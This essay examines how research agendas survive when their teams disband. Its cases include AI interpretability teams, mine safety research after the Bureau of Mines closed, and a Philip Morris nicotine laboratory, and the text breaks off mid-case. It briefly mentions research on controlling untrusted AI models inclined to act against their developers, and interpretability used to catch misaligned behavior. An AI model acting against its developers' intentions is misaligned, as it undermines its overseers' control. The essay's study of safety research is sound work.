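# What happens to a safety research agenda when its dedicated team disbands

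## What a research agenda needs in order to outlive its team

A research agenda is a connected set of questions, methods and planned work that a group pursues over years. Governments and companies sometimes give an agenda a dedicated team, with its own leader, staff and budget, whose main task is that agenda. Research on dangers is often organized this way, including research on coal mine accidents and on AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Many such teams eventually disband, either because the host organization dismisses or reassigns the members or because the members leave. Work on the team's questions may or may not continue elsewhere.

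Several of the cases below come from alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. AI companies do much of this research themselves because they have the unreleased models, the evidence of how those models misbehave, and the large amounts of computing power that many experiments need.

### An agenda that changed employers

Mechanistic interpretability illustrates the difference between an agenda and a team. Researchers in this field try to work out what the individual parts of a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, compute. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts how Chris Olah pursued the work first at Google and then at OpenAI, before the two men left to start Anthropic and made it a central part of the company's direction. Up to 2020, researchers studied image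 models and found, for instance, a neuron that detects cars by checking for wheels underneath. At Anthropic they turned to language models, and in 2021 they worked out some of the mathematics and wrote the software that this required. They write that the Transformer Circuits Thread, the series where they publish, "builds heavily" on the Circuits thread, an earlier series in the online journal Distill. By Amodei's account, several companies, nonprofits and academic groups now work on the subject, so it no longer depends on any single employer.

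A team can also drop its agenda without disbanding. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved over the past year from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team kept its name and stayed at Anthropic, so counting teams would not have revealed the change.

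### Six things an agenda depends on

A research agenda most obviously needs people who know which questions are still open and want to answer them. Some of what they know is tacit knowledge, know-how that people hold and pass on by working together. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". In the classic study, *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) looked at how scientists learned to build a new type of carbon dioxide laser. He later recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* that nobody could make one work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had a working laser. That result is strong, but it concerns only one temperamental device. Software is probably easier to pass on, since a stranger can at least run the code, but they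 may still not know which settings matter or which experiments failed without being written up.

A research agenda also needs money and equipment, and when money runs short, people soon leave. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), a study of interruptions in US research grants, followed the staff of laboratories that depended on a single R01, the standard project grant of the National Institutes of Health. After an interruption, staff were 2.6 percentage points more likely to have neither a US job nor a publication in a given year, but only 0.4 points more likely to be without a US job and still publishing. Most of those who left US employment therefore seem to have left research as well. These losses followed an interruption in funding, which is a milder shock than a closure.

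Some research agendas depend more on equipment than others. Amodei argues that many parts of interpretability don't need huge computational resources and suit academics and independent researchers. But an experiment on a company's newest unreleased model stops when the researcher loses access.

Records, which include papers, data, code and internal memos, can be lost even though they look like the safest of the six. In 2013 the Canadian government ordered the closure of five of the seven libraries of its Department of Fisheries and Oceans. According to *10 quick tips for making your software outlive your job* (2025), no one knows how many thousands of volumes of irreplaceable environmental records the closures destroyed, and even the scientists directly affected made no plans in case it happened again. For digital archives, *Disappearing repositories* (2023) points out that the moment of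 shutdown is often unclear, because an operator may close a data repository entirely, scale it down, or take it apart and reuse the pieces. In a more benign case, one consortium closed its shared repository only after the members had gradually moved their data to their own institutions.

A mandate is a requirement, set by law or written policy, that some body do the work. Where one exists, a host that disbands a team still has to assign the work to somebody else, at least on paper. Mandates are hard to write for young fields such as interpretability. Amodei, one of the field's most prominent advocates, opposed a legal requirement for now on the grounds that nobody knows what the law should require of companies. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. A public description of a team's work is weaker still. Anthropic's *Alignment*, a page on the company's website,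 names a team and lists its tasks, so outsiders can see who is responsible for them, but it creates no duty and the company could quickly rewrite it.

The last requirement is an audience that uses the results, such as a regulator, a group of engineers or other researchers. These users give the host a reason to keep funding the work, and they complain if the results stop. Their needs also influence the agenda. One reason Lindsey gives for the change at Anthropic is that staff increasingly need interpretability to catch misaligned behavior as it happens and to investigate incidents afterward. Such demand makes it easier to postpone a team's older, slower questions.

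### What disbanding does to each of them

Whether an agenda outlives its team depends in large part on how the members leave. The table shows the likely effect of each kind of ending on the six things an agenda needs. These effects are inferred from what the six things are, and nobody has measured them individually.

| | Host dismisses the staff | Staff leave together | Host reassigns the staff |
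|---|---|---|---|
| People | They scatter, and some quit the field | They remain a working group | They remain employees with other tasks |
| Tacit knowledge | Individuals keep pieces of it, which fade without practice | Most of it moves with the group | It stays within reach until people forget or resign |
| Money and equipment | The host keeps both | The host keeps both, and the group must find its own | The host keeps both and can spend them on other work |
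| Records | Internal files stay behind with nobody to explain them | The group can use what it published and must leave the rest | Former members can explain the files if they still have access |
| Mandate | The host still has the duty and needs new staff for it | The host still has the duty and has lost its experts | The duty can pass to people who have other priorities |
| Audience | Users lose their contacts | Outside users can follow the group, while inside users lose it | Inside users know whom to ask, while outsiders may see fewer papers |

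Departure as a group looks like the best of these endings for an agenda, provided that somebody funds a new home and the work can continue without the old host's equipment. Reassignment is the hardest to judge from outside. In August 2026, the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech reported in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into global affairs. The worry was about access, independence and the ability to detect threats, all of which can decline even if everyone keeps their job.

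People can disagree about whether a team has disbanded at all. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, remains.

### Four outcomes and their signs

After a team disbands, its whole agenda can have one of four outcomes, or separate lines of work within it can have different ones.

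Transfer means the agenda passes to a new host together with staff or funds. The signs are that former members publish together under a new affiliation and cite their old work, and that the new host advertises jobs in the subject, gives it a budget and names somebody to run it. Most of these signs appeared after Olah's move to Anthropic.

When an agenda fragments, parts of it continue in separate places, but nobody is responsible for the whole. Former members still publish, but with different colleagues, and each new paper draws on only part of the old agenda. Job postings may mention one method but none of the questions that originally connected it to the other methods. The most informative sign is that no organization names an owner for the complete agenda or budgets for it.

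An agenda is dormant when almost nobody works on it but its records survive. New papers and job postings mostly stop and the agenda loses its budget, but the old documents remain readable and are occasionally cited. In interpretability, the direct study of neurons came close to this. The field began with it, then largely gave it up because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second models to separate those concepts and studied the second models instead.

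In his 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata goes back to the neurons themselves and argues that the field misread its evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early work, had looked interpretable. He reports that 99 to 100% of them are interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data. Cammarata used to be a researcher at OpenAI and now works at the startup Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, so this line of research resumed at a different employer.

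An agenda has disappeared when nobody works on its questions and nobody could resume the work from what remains. Citations stop, the files are gone or unreadable, and any later researcher who comes to the same question starts from nothing. For the first several years, disappearance looks just like dormancy, and only a revival or a failed search for the records shows which it was.

Citations are the easiest of these signs to count, but also the easiest to misread. *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Evolution of Physics Research* (2018) classifies a field as continuing when authors cite the same group of papers together year after year, and as splitting when that group breaks into smaller, separate ones. A field dissolves when its problems have been "solved or abandoned". This is a serious problem for anyone studying safety research, because citation patterns look the same whether a danger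 was solved or neglected.

How long an agenda appears to last also depends on how analysts group papers. *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017) cites a finding that about 44% of research fronts fail to continue into the next period when analysts group papers one year at a time by which ones are cited together. When analysts link papers by direct citation over windows of ten years or more, most topics last for many years. A finding that an agenda ended the year after its team disbanded may therefore be due more to the method than to any change in the research.

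Companies also keep some work to themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found none on controlling untrusted AIs, which means making a model less dangerous even if it is inclined to act against its developer's intentions. This is weak evidence that the companies did no such work, because, as IAPS, the think tank behind the study, notes, some research may stay unpublished for good reasons, such as keeping adversaries from learning how safeguards work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* usefully tracks work that did not succeed, but it too relies only on public information.

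### The missing counterfactual

How much disbanding a team reduced its research output depends on how much the team would have published had it stayed together, which nobody can observe. Suppose a team publishes ten papers a year, disbands, and its former members then publish four a year between them. The loss is six papers a year if the team would have kept publishing ten. It is zero if good questions were running out and the team would have fallen to four anyway, and twenty-six if the field was booming and the team would have reached thirty.

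An agenda's decline can also cause its team to disband. Managers close teams whose results have disappointed them, and good researchers tend to leave a declining agenda before the team is closed. A historian who starts from the date of closure will get the order wrong in these cases. Looking at the years before the closure helps, as does studying closures caused by outside events, such as an election or a budget fight, that had little to do with the quality of the work. The larger statistical studies of broken-up teams try to handle this problem with comparison groups. A single case has no comparison group, so it can offer at most a plausible chain of events.

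None of this shows whether an agenda deserved to continue. Ending one can be the right decision, because the question may have been answered, the method may have failed, or the same people may be able to do more good elsewhere. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly, with empirical feedback on its progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, explains the change. They had been pursuing the agenda themselves, so their case for dropping it is much better evidence than a manager's memo. It is not conclusive, and if Cammarata is right about neurons, part of the field abandoned a good approach because of a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors,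 warns that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. That is a reason to want more safety research in total, but it doesn't settle which agendas should be funded.

### How the cases were chosen

Four of the seven cases come from outside AI: US mine safety research after the government abolished the Bureau of Mines, a nicotine laboratory that Philip Morris closed in 1984, US research on firearm injuries after Congress cut its funding in 1996, and the molten-salt nuclear reactor. The other three are the AI ethics teams that companies broke up between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, and the teams that OpenAI reorganized after it. All seven are worth including because outsiders can follow at least some of the people, money and records in each, and because they differ in who ended the work and why.

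The seven cases are not a random sample. A closure gets into the public record when somebody protests, sues, testifies or talks to a reporter, so quiet endings are missing, probably including most of the sensible ones. Agendas that disappeared completely are missing too, since nobody is left to write their history. The older cases have decades of aftermath to study and the newest only a few months, so an AI agenda that looks dead at the end of 2026 may only be dormant. The cases can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, but not how likely it is.

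## US mine safety research after the Bureau of Mines was abolished

Congress abolished the US Bureau of Mines in 1996 but told the government to continue the Bureau's research on miners' health and safety. The researchers and their laboratories went to the federal National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The case shows how much an agenda can change even when a government tries to preserve it. Nearly thirty years later, another administration tried to dismiss the researchers who had inherited the work, then reinstated them.

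### How Congress closed the Bureau

Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910, after coal mine explosions killed more than 600 miners in December 1907 alone. Its engineers tested explosives, studied how methane and coal dust ignite, and looked for better ways to support mine roofs. The Bureau also did research on metals, collected mineral statistics and produced helium. *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research* (Breslin, 2010) dates the Bureau's decline to 1973, when the government moved its safety inspectors to a separate agency, now called the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA).

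The Bureau was in trouble partly because it helped an industry mine public land while its parent, the Department of the Interior, increasingly saw its job as preserving that land. In 1994 the Bureau's managers proposed a shift toward environmental research, arguing that the important safety problems of twenty years earlier had "largely been solved or at least mitigated" and that research on them should shrink or stop. The 1995 budget was to cut health and safety research by about 12 percent and raise environmental research by 25 percent. Researchers at laboratories that stood to lose work began looking for transfers, retirement or other jobs, so safety research was losing people before any vote to close the Bureau.

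In 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress on a platform, the Contract with America, that included a promise to end the Bureau. In July 1995 the House passed a budget bill with only enough money to shut the Bureau down. The Senate wanted to keep it open, but in September negotiators for the two chambers agreed to close it and give some of its functions to other agencies. In Breslin's account, nobody justified the closure by saying that the safety research had failed, which makes the case easier to interpret than one in which managers close a disappointing team.

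More than 1,200 employees lost their jobs, about 600 moved to other agencies, and six of the nine research centers closed. The Bureau's health and safety research stayed together, but much of its other surviving work was split among agencies. The Department of Energy took a materials laboratory in Oregon and the environmental research in Pittsburgh, the US Geological Survey took the mineral statistics, and the Bureau of Land Management ran the helium plant until it closed in 1998.

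That research still took a large cut. *Mining Safety and Health Research at NIOSH* (2007), a report by an outside committee of the National Academies, put the Bureau's health and safety research budget at about $42 million in 1995 and the amount that reached NIOSH at about $26 million, 38 percent less. The Minneapolis laboratory, which had done some of this work, was among those that closed. Given the Bureau managers' plans, some of the money would probably have been lost anyway, but the reduction in the 1995 budget was only about a third as large.

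### From the Department of Energy to NIOSH

The health and safety research staff in Pittsburgh and Spokane first went to the Department of Energy, in early 1996, because Congress had not decided which agency should take over their work permanently. They could stay there or move to MSHA or NIOSH. Linda Rosenstock, the director of NIOSH, argued strongly for her institute, and in February the White House budget office agreed. NIOSH took over day-to-day management on June 20, while the researchers were still at the Department of Energy. On October 11, 1996, 413 positions moved to NIOSH, 336 in Pittsburgh and 77 in Spokane.

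Congress expected NIOSH to keep the mine safety research unit intact so that the group's "collective experience and expertise" would survive. It also recommended a new associate director for mining who would report directly to the head of the institute. NIOSH created the post and put the researchers in their own Office of Mine Safety and Health Research. This was a sensible precaution, because NIOSH studies every kind of workplace and without a separate office could easily have reassigned mining engineers to other industries one at a time.

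The researchers kept their equipment too, some of it very hard to replace. Pittsburgh had an experimental coal mine and a machine that presses on roof supports with the force of a real mine roof. At the Lake Lynn Laboratory, a former limestone mine that the Bureau had leased since 1982, researchers could set off full-scale explosions. The National Academies committee thought some of the program's contributions would have been impossible without such facilities. People who knew how to run these experiments stayed with the equipment, so most of the tacit knowledge had a good chance of surviving the move.

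The program's output also held up after the transfer, at between 110 and 176 papers, workshops, videos and other products a year from 1996 to 2005. Some research continued without interruption. For example, a portable device that the Bureau had developed for measuring the gas in coal samples won an industry award in 1997, when its inventors already worked for NIOSH. These counts show that the researchers did not spend years just recovering from the reorganization, but they are weak evidence of quality, since over half of the publications were conference papers.

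### New priorities in a health agency

The choice of research problems changed most. NIOSH is part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a public health agency, while the Bureau had been created in response to mine explosions. CDC's *Transfer of Bureau of Mines Health and Safety Research Programs*, a report Congress received in February 1998, shows how resources were divided in 1997. Disaster prevention and response took 49 percent and injury prevention 37 percent, while dust and toxic substances received only 10 percent and hearing loss 4 percent.

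NIOSH planned to expand its health research and to support this by reducing research on fires, explosives, computer-assisted mining and ground control (keeping a mine's roof and walls from collapsing). It also planned to pay more attention to surface mines and to mines for materials other than coal. The case for more health research was strong, because about 10 percent of underground coal miners were still breathing more coal dust than the law allowed, miners were still developing dust diseases at what CDC called "an alarming rate", and as many as 90 percent of 50-year-old miners had significant hearing loss.

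The argument for doing less research on disasters was weaker. CDC pointed out that coal production had risen over the previous decade without more deaths, and that disasters from fires and explosions had become much less common. But the research that NIOSH now planned to reduce may have contributed to those improvements. A period without disasters is also poor evidence about how likely they are. If major explosions happen on average once every five years, about one decade in seven will have none by chance. Dust disease and deafness show up in every survey, so an agency that sets priorities by counting recent cases will tend to move money toward them.

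CDC told Congress that NIOSH needed enough expertise in ground control, fires and explosions to help prevent "low probability but high impact events", and it committed NIOSH to maintaining "appropriate capabilities" in these areas. It did not say how many people or how much money that would take, so nobody could later show that NIOSH had failed to maintain them.

The shift was well under way by 2005. The table compares the 1997 percentages with shares calculated from the National Academies' budget figures for 2005. The 2005 shares exclude training, surveillance and costs that served several goals, and count ground control as disaster research, as NIOSH apparently did in 1997.

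| Research area | 1997 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Dust and respiratory disease | 10% | 20% |
| Hearing loss | 4% | 14% |
| Injuries | 37% | 27% |
| Disasters and ground control | 49% | 39% |

The total budget grew only from $25.4 million in 1998 to about $27 million in 2004, then rose to $30.6 million in 2005. New work on health therefore had to come largely at the expense of other work. Between 1998 and 2005, full-time positions fell from 56 to 38 in disaster prevention and from 70 to 37 in traumatic injury. Ground control did better than NIOSH had planned. Its funding rose by 29 percent and it lost only 4 percent of its positions, although NIOSH may have made the cuts there before 1998.

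The fall in disaster staff may be less of a broken promise than it seems. The National Academies committee thought attrition might explain part of the drop. In 2001, NIOSH also moved the people working on self-rescuers, the portable oxygen supplies that miners use to escape a fire or explosion, to a new laboratory for protective equipment. The remaining group was still inventing things, and in 2006 it won an award for a hand-held meter that shines light on a dust sample to estimate whether it could explode. Mines spread white rock dust over black coal dust to prevent explosions, so a mixture that reflects more light is safer. Mine operators had previously waited weeks for a laboratory to test their samples.

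Still, the committee worried about the loss of experienced researchers. It reported a critical shortage of mine safety researchers that had lasted for more than a decade, especially in explosions, fires and rescue, and warned that the knowledge needed for good disaster research could suffer unless NIOSH soon hired and trained replacements. NIOSH had kept the group together, as Congress wanted, but a group that does not recruit still loses its tacit knowledge, though more slowly than if it had disbanded.

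The extra health research produced a useful device, a wearable dust monitor that miners could read during their shift. A laboratory had to weigh the filter from the standard dust sampler, so miners learned a week or more later that they had breathed too much dust. In 1996 the Secretary of Labor asked NIOSH for something better. NIOSH first tried a monitor mounted on mining machines, but found that its readings did not reliably match what individual miners breathed. In 1999 NIOSH turned to a wearable monitor, which it built into the miner's cap lamp unit. MSHA approved the device for underground coal mines in 2008.

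In hindsight, the attention to dust was justified. Breslin reports that among underground miners with 25 or more years of work, the share with black lung, the disease that coal dust causes, fell from 35 percent in the mid-1970s to 4 percent in the late 1990s, but then started rising again. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report for two Appalachian advocacy groups, cites NIOSH findings from August 2026 that about 32 percent of veteran underground miners in Central Appalachia now have the disease. That figure is for the worst-affected region, so it is not directly comparable with Breslin's. In *Appalachia's black lung rates highest in nearly 50 years as miners' protections* (Berkes and Hicks, 2026), mining experts blamed silica dust, which miners breathe when they cut through rock to reach thin coal seams.

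NIOSH had picked the right problem but could not solve it by research alone. In 1995 it recommended halving the legal limit for coal dust. Only MSHA could change the limit, and by 2010 it had not proposed a change.

### The disasters of 2006

On January 2, 2006, an explosion at the Sago Mine in West Virginia killed 12 miners. A fire at another West Virginia mine killed two later that month, and in May an explosion at the Darby mine in Kentucky killed five. Congress responded with the MINER Act, which required wireless communication and tracking underground, faster rescue teams and stronger seals around abandoned parts of mines. The act also made NIOSH's Office of Mine Safety and Health Research permanent by law. Previously, the office had depended on NIOSH's decision and the wishes of a congressional committee.

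The evidence does not show that the cuts in disaster research caused these deaths. The explosions at Sago and Darby started in sealed, abandoned areas. Breslin counts 12 such explosions in US coal mines since 1986, a decade before the Bureau closed, and most of them destroyed the seals. A larger research program might have exposed the weakness of the seals sooner, but it might equally have failed to get the rules changed, as happened with the dust limit.

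The disasters tested whether NIOSH had kept enough expertise to help in an emergency, and on the whole it had. In 2007 its researchers published calculations of the pressures that explosions in sealed areas could produce. MSHA used them when it raised the required strength of seals from 20 pounds per square inch to 50 if the mine monitors the air behind the seal and keeps it from becoming explosive, or 120 if it does not. NIOSH also tested commercial refuge chambers, where trapped miners can wait for rescue, and found faults that could delay setting them up. MSHA issued its rule on refuges at the end of 2008. NIOSH could hardly have done this work so quickly without specialists and test facilities.

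Funding rose after mine disasters, and the National Academies committee reported that Sago had led to more money for research on communications, escape and survival. By 2009 the mining program had a budget of $40.6 million, a third more than in 2005, but only about 225 employees. NIOSH had taken over 413 positions in 1996, and the committee's figures imply about 285 by 1998. Part of that early drop may reflect how staff were counted, since NIOSH put some of the Bureau's administrative staff in a separate office, but the long decline is clear.

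### Did the country lose its expertise?

Two months after the Sago mine disaster, Thomas Novak, who headed the mining engineering department at Virginia Tech, told a Senate committee that because of falling budgets and the end of the Bureau, the United States had "lost much of its expertise in mine safety research" and the leading centers had moved to countries such as Australia (summarized in Virginia Tech's *Thomas Novak testifies before U.S. Senate Committee on Mining Safety*). By his figures, federal funding for mine safety research fell from about $140 million in 1979 to about $30 million in 1999.

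Most of that fall seems to have come before the closure, during a long contraction. The National Academies committee put all of the Bureau's mining research at about $52 million in 1995, so if the two totals cover similar work, about four-fifths of the decline Novak reports happened while the Bureau still existed.

Nearly all of the remaining money went to NIOSH's own two laboratories, and Novak said universities' loss of research contracts had "devastated mining engineering education". Half of the university programs that existed twenty years earlier had closed. An industry society estimated that mining would need 300 to 400 new graduates a year, but universities had produced 69 the previous year. Novak had an interest in describing the situation as bleak, because he wanted Congress to fund university research, which would have benefited departments like his. But the graduation figures are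 hard to dismiss, and they help explain why NIOSH had trouble replacing people who retired.

A year later, the National Academies committee seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. It gave NIOSH's mining program 4 out of 5 for both relevance and impact from 1997 to 2005. A 4 for relevance meant that the research addressed high-priority subjects and was adequately connected to workplace improvements. A 4 for impact meant that the program had made a moderate contribution to safety and health, or had produced important new knowledge whose benefits nobody had yet documented.

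The scores for individual areas are more informative. The committee rated the program's contributions as major in respiratory disease and traumatic injury and as moderate in hearing loss and ground control. It called contributions to disaster prevention only "likely", a word used for a score of 3 on the same scale. This lowest-rated area included the subject that had dominated the Bureau's agenda and in which experienced people were hardest to replace. Lower staffing can't be the whole explanation, though, because traumatic injury had lost an even larger share of its positions and still got the top rating. Contributions to preventing rare disasters are also harder to demonstrate, because the absence of an explosion does not show whether research helped.

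The scores of 4 are limited evidence of the program's quality. The committee relied largely on evidence the program had prepared about itself, and it gave some credit for research that might help. It admitted that it could not measure how much NIOSH had improved mine safety, separately from better equipment, new laws and safer management. It also had no comparable score for the Bureau in 1995, so the scores cannot be used to judge whether the move made the research better or worse.

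Novak and the committee can both be right, because the surviving program did useful work while the wider supply of trained people and university research it depended on had shrunk. The committee also complained of the shortage of specialists.

### The layoffs of 2025

On April 1, 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced 10,000 job cuts in his department, which includes NIOSH. The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2026) says the cuts affected nearly 900 people at NIOSH, two-thirds of its staff, while AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, says 90 percent received layoff notices. The people the department tried to dismiss included the mining researchers in Pittsburgh and Spokane, even though the MINER Act had made their office permanent.

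The administration's 2026 budget request kept money for mining research while cutting NIOSH's overall funding from $362.8 million to $73.2 million. Safety+Health's *Senate appropriations bill would keep safety agencies’ funding intact* reports that $66.5 million of the request was for mining research, more than the whole mining program had in 2009. The administration was proposing to fund the research but get rid of the people who knew how to do it, apparently assuming that somebody else could do the work.

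After a coal miner named Harry Wiley sued, a federal judge ruled in his favor in May 2025, and the division that tracks black lung and screens individual miners got its staff back (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Staff at the laboratory that certifies respirators also returned. The engineers who work on preventing mining-related disease heard nothing, and NPR (2025) reported that more than 140 mining employees in Pittsburgh and Spokane were still due to lose their jobs. A working miner can show a court that he has lost a screening much more easily than anyone can show that they have lost the benefit of research that might prevent an explosion in ten years.

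The recall of other units "crushed morale" among the mining researchers, Brendan Demich, a union official in the Pittsburgh division, told the Pennsylvania Capital-Star. He said many colleagues took it as a sign that nobody would save them. A separate lawsuit against the health department kept the dismissals from taking effect, so the researchers stayed on the payroll, and most spent about nine months on leave.

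On January 13, 2026, the department withdrew the layoff notices without explaining why. Northey (2026) reported in *Federal mine safety staffers head back to work* that more than 170 mine safety staff were reinstated. About 100 of them worked in Pittsburgh, according to Karbal (2026) in *After a year of uncertainty, federal mine safety research employees in Pa*. The department did not offer reinstatement to people who had resigned or retired in the meantime.

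Two union stewards estimated the staff losses in Spokane in The Spokesman-Review's *After 9 months of uncertainty, federal workplace safety agency NIOSH brings back* (2026). Brad Seymour, a mining engineer, thought the Spokane Mining Research Division had lost roughly a quarter of its staff. Tristan Victoroff, an epidemiologist, put the loss at about half in the neighboring Western States Division, which studies dangers to wildland firefighters, fishing crews and oil workers. That division's director and deputy director were among those who left. Both stewards were fighting the layoffs, and the department did not answer the newspaper's questions about how it would continue the work of those who had gone. But even if their estimates are somewhat high, the two divisions lost many of their staff during a nine-month interruption, without anyone formally disbanding them.

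Many of those who left the Spokane office were younger researchers who went to private companies, where mining engineers earn more. Their departure is particularly bad for a field that was already short of successors in 2007. Victoroff said supervisors had told him they would not be free to fill the vacancies.

Jerry Poplin, formerly the mining division's associate director for science, waited about six months before taking a university job in Virginia. He expected restarting the research to take longer than anyone anticipated and said that some of it "is going to be completely lost", though he did not name particular projects. He blamed the departure of key employees, unmaintained equipment, and outside partners who no longer trusted the government to finish what it started. The partners may be the hardest to replace, because the program does much of its testing in working mines, at some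 cost to the companies that own them. Victoroff also doubted that his division could simply resume its work where it had stopped.

### Protection through the budget

Members of Congress from both parties had objected to the layoffs. The budget bill that the House passed in January 2026 gave NIOSH $366.8 million, slightly more than the year before. It also included language negotiated by Senator Patty Murray of Washington to protect NIOSH's programs in seven states, including Pennsylvania and Washington, and the staff who were in place there on March 30, 2025. Congress completed the spending package in early February with the same amount for NIOSH.

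The 2026 language protects mining research more specifically than the 1996 language did. In 1996, a congressional committee said it expected NIOSH to preserve the group's expertise, and NIOSH, whose director had wanted the program, willingly complied. The 2026 language was written for a department that had just tried to dismiss the staff, so it specifies the places and the date from which to count. An official who wanted to close the Spokane laboratory would find it harder to argue that another office was doing equivalent work.

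But the budget language could not bring back the people who had already left. A budget law also normally lasts for one year, so supporters have to persuade Congress to renew the protection annually. Congress can use budget bills to discourage research too, as it did with research on firearm injuries in 1996.

The argument resumed within months, when the White House requested $92.2 million for NIOSH for 2027. It also proposed merging what remained of the agency, including mining research, into a new National Center for Chemicals and Toxins, according to Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*. In June 2026 the House committee instead approved $311.2 million, about 15 percent less than NIOSH had for 2026. The committee's bill did not follow the administration's plan to restructure the federal health department, according to *House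 Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026) by NACCHO, an association of local health departments.

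## Philip Morris's nicotine laboratory, closed in 1984

In April 1984, Philip Morris closed a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, where Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele studied the effects of nicotine on rats. The company did not try to keep the researchers together, as Congress had tried to do with the safety researchers when it abolished the Bureau of Mines. It also stopped DeNoble and Mele from publishing their most important paper, which appeared only in 2006. By then other researchers had independently run similar experiments. Research on the laboratory's main question therefore continued, although no other institution took over its staff, equipment or files.

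### Why a cigarette company tested nicotine on rats

Victor DeNoble told a federal court in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* that Philip Morris hired him in 1980 to help find a nicotine analogue, a chemical with a slightly different structure from nicotine. The company wanted to replace the nicotine in tobacco with an analogue that would reward the brain as nicotine does without straining the heart and blood vessels, so that it could sell a "safer" cigarette. The plan assumed that people smoke mainly for nicotine's effects on the brain, and DeNoble never heard anyone at the company seriously dispute this.

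DeNoble's group tested several hundred analogues and used self-administration, among other methods, to tell whether rats found them rewarding. The researchers surgically connected a rat's vein to a pump and put the rat in a chamber with two levers. One lever made the pump deliver a dose of the drug, and the other did nothing. If the rat pressed the working lever more often and kept doing so, the drug was a reinforcer, something an animal will work to get. Outside researchers had already tried this with nicotine, but they had used food to encourage the rats, so it was hard to tell whether the rats wanted the nicotine itself. DeNoble's group managed without food by delivering each dose in 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13.

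The main experiment used 18 rats in 24-hour sessions. The rats pressed a lever more for nicotine than for salt water, and took fewer doses when the researchers also gave them nicotine without their having to press. As the number of presses required per dose rose to six, the rats pressed more and took about as many doses as before, but beyond six they began to give up. Nicotine was a weak reinforcer compared with cocaine, but DeNoble points out that alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats, so the result is a poor guide to how strongly nicotine affects people.

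Tests with two other drugs showed that nicotine was acting in the brain. Mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, reduced the number of doses the rats took, while hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, made no difference.

These findings were awkward for a company that denied its product was addictive. The National Institute on Drug Abuse, a government agency, used the same basic test to judge whether people were likely to abuse a drug. DeNoble wrote memos telling managers that he did not think self-administration alone could prove addiction. But Mele also found that rats developed tolerance, needing higher doses over time to show the same effects. And rats worked harder for nicotine mixed with acetaldehyde, another chemical in cigarette smoke, than for either one alone. Executives in New York wanted to know which ratio of the two was most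 reinforcing. The company considered this work so confidential that the researchers at first had to call acetaldehyde "E-44".

### Which results the company let out

For about the first two years, DeNoble's group could not discuss its experiments even with other Philip Morris researchers, and the animals arrived at night or very early in the morning. Papers needed approval from research managers and the legal department in New York. Managers blocked Mele's tolerance study and a paper on the parts of the brain where nicotine acts. The only study they encouraged DeNoble to publish found that rats behaved normally when their nicotine suddenly stopped.

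The company's public arguments help explain that choice. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts that in 1994 Philip Morris still relied on a traditional definition, under which an addictive drug must cause intoxication, withdrawal and tolerance. Under that definition, finding no withdrawal in a study supported the company's case, but finding tolerance weakened it.

In January 1983 the company let DeNoble submit the self-administration paper to the journal Psychopharmacology, which accepted it after peer review and scheduled it for September. But in July managers told him to withdraw it. He does not remember the exact reason, but thinks his manager, Jim Charles, said that the New York office considered the timing wrong and would try to publish later.

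Lawyers had by then spent months reading and copying the laboratory's files. MUSC's online exhibit *1980 – 1999 Cigarette Marketers Try to Hold On* quotes a letter that Patrick Sirridge of the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon sent to Philip Morris on July 27, 1983. Sirridge warned that tolerance is often cited as a hallmark of addiction, and concluded that doing and publishing nicotine research "clearly seems ill advised from a litigation point of view". The letter may have come after the order to withdraw the paper, so it can't prove why the order was given, but it shows what the lawyers were worried about that month.

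### The closure and the years of silence

According to the exhibit, the laboratory closed within days of this advice, but DeNoble said it ran for another eight months while managers looked for alternatives. In September 1983 they considered three options that could each have kept the group together: sending the researchers to a company laboratory in Switzerland, placing them at a university, or having them set up an independent laboratory under contract to Philip Morris.

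In November Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble remembers as president of Philip Morris USA, came to watch rats press a lever for nicotine. He asked whether this meant nicotine was addicting, and the company lawyer beside him told DeNoble not to answer. Even so, in January 1984 managers told the group to expand its laboratories.

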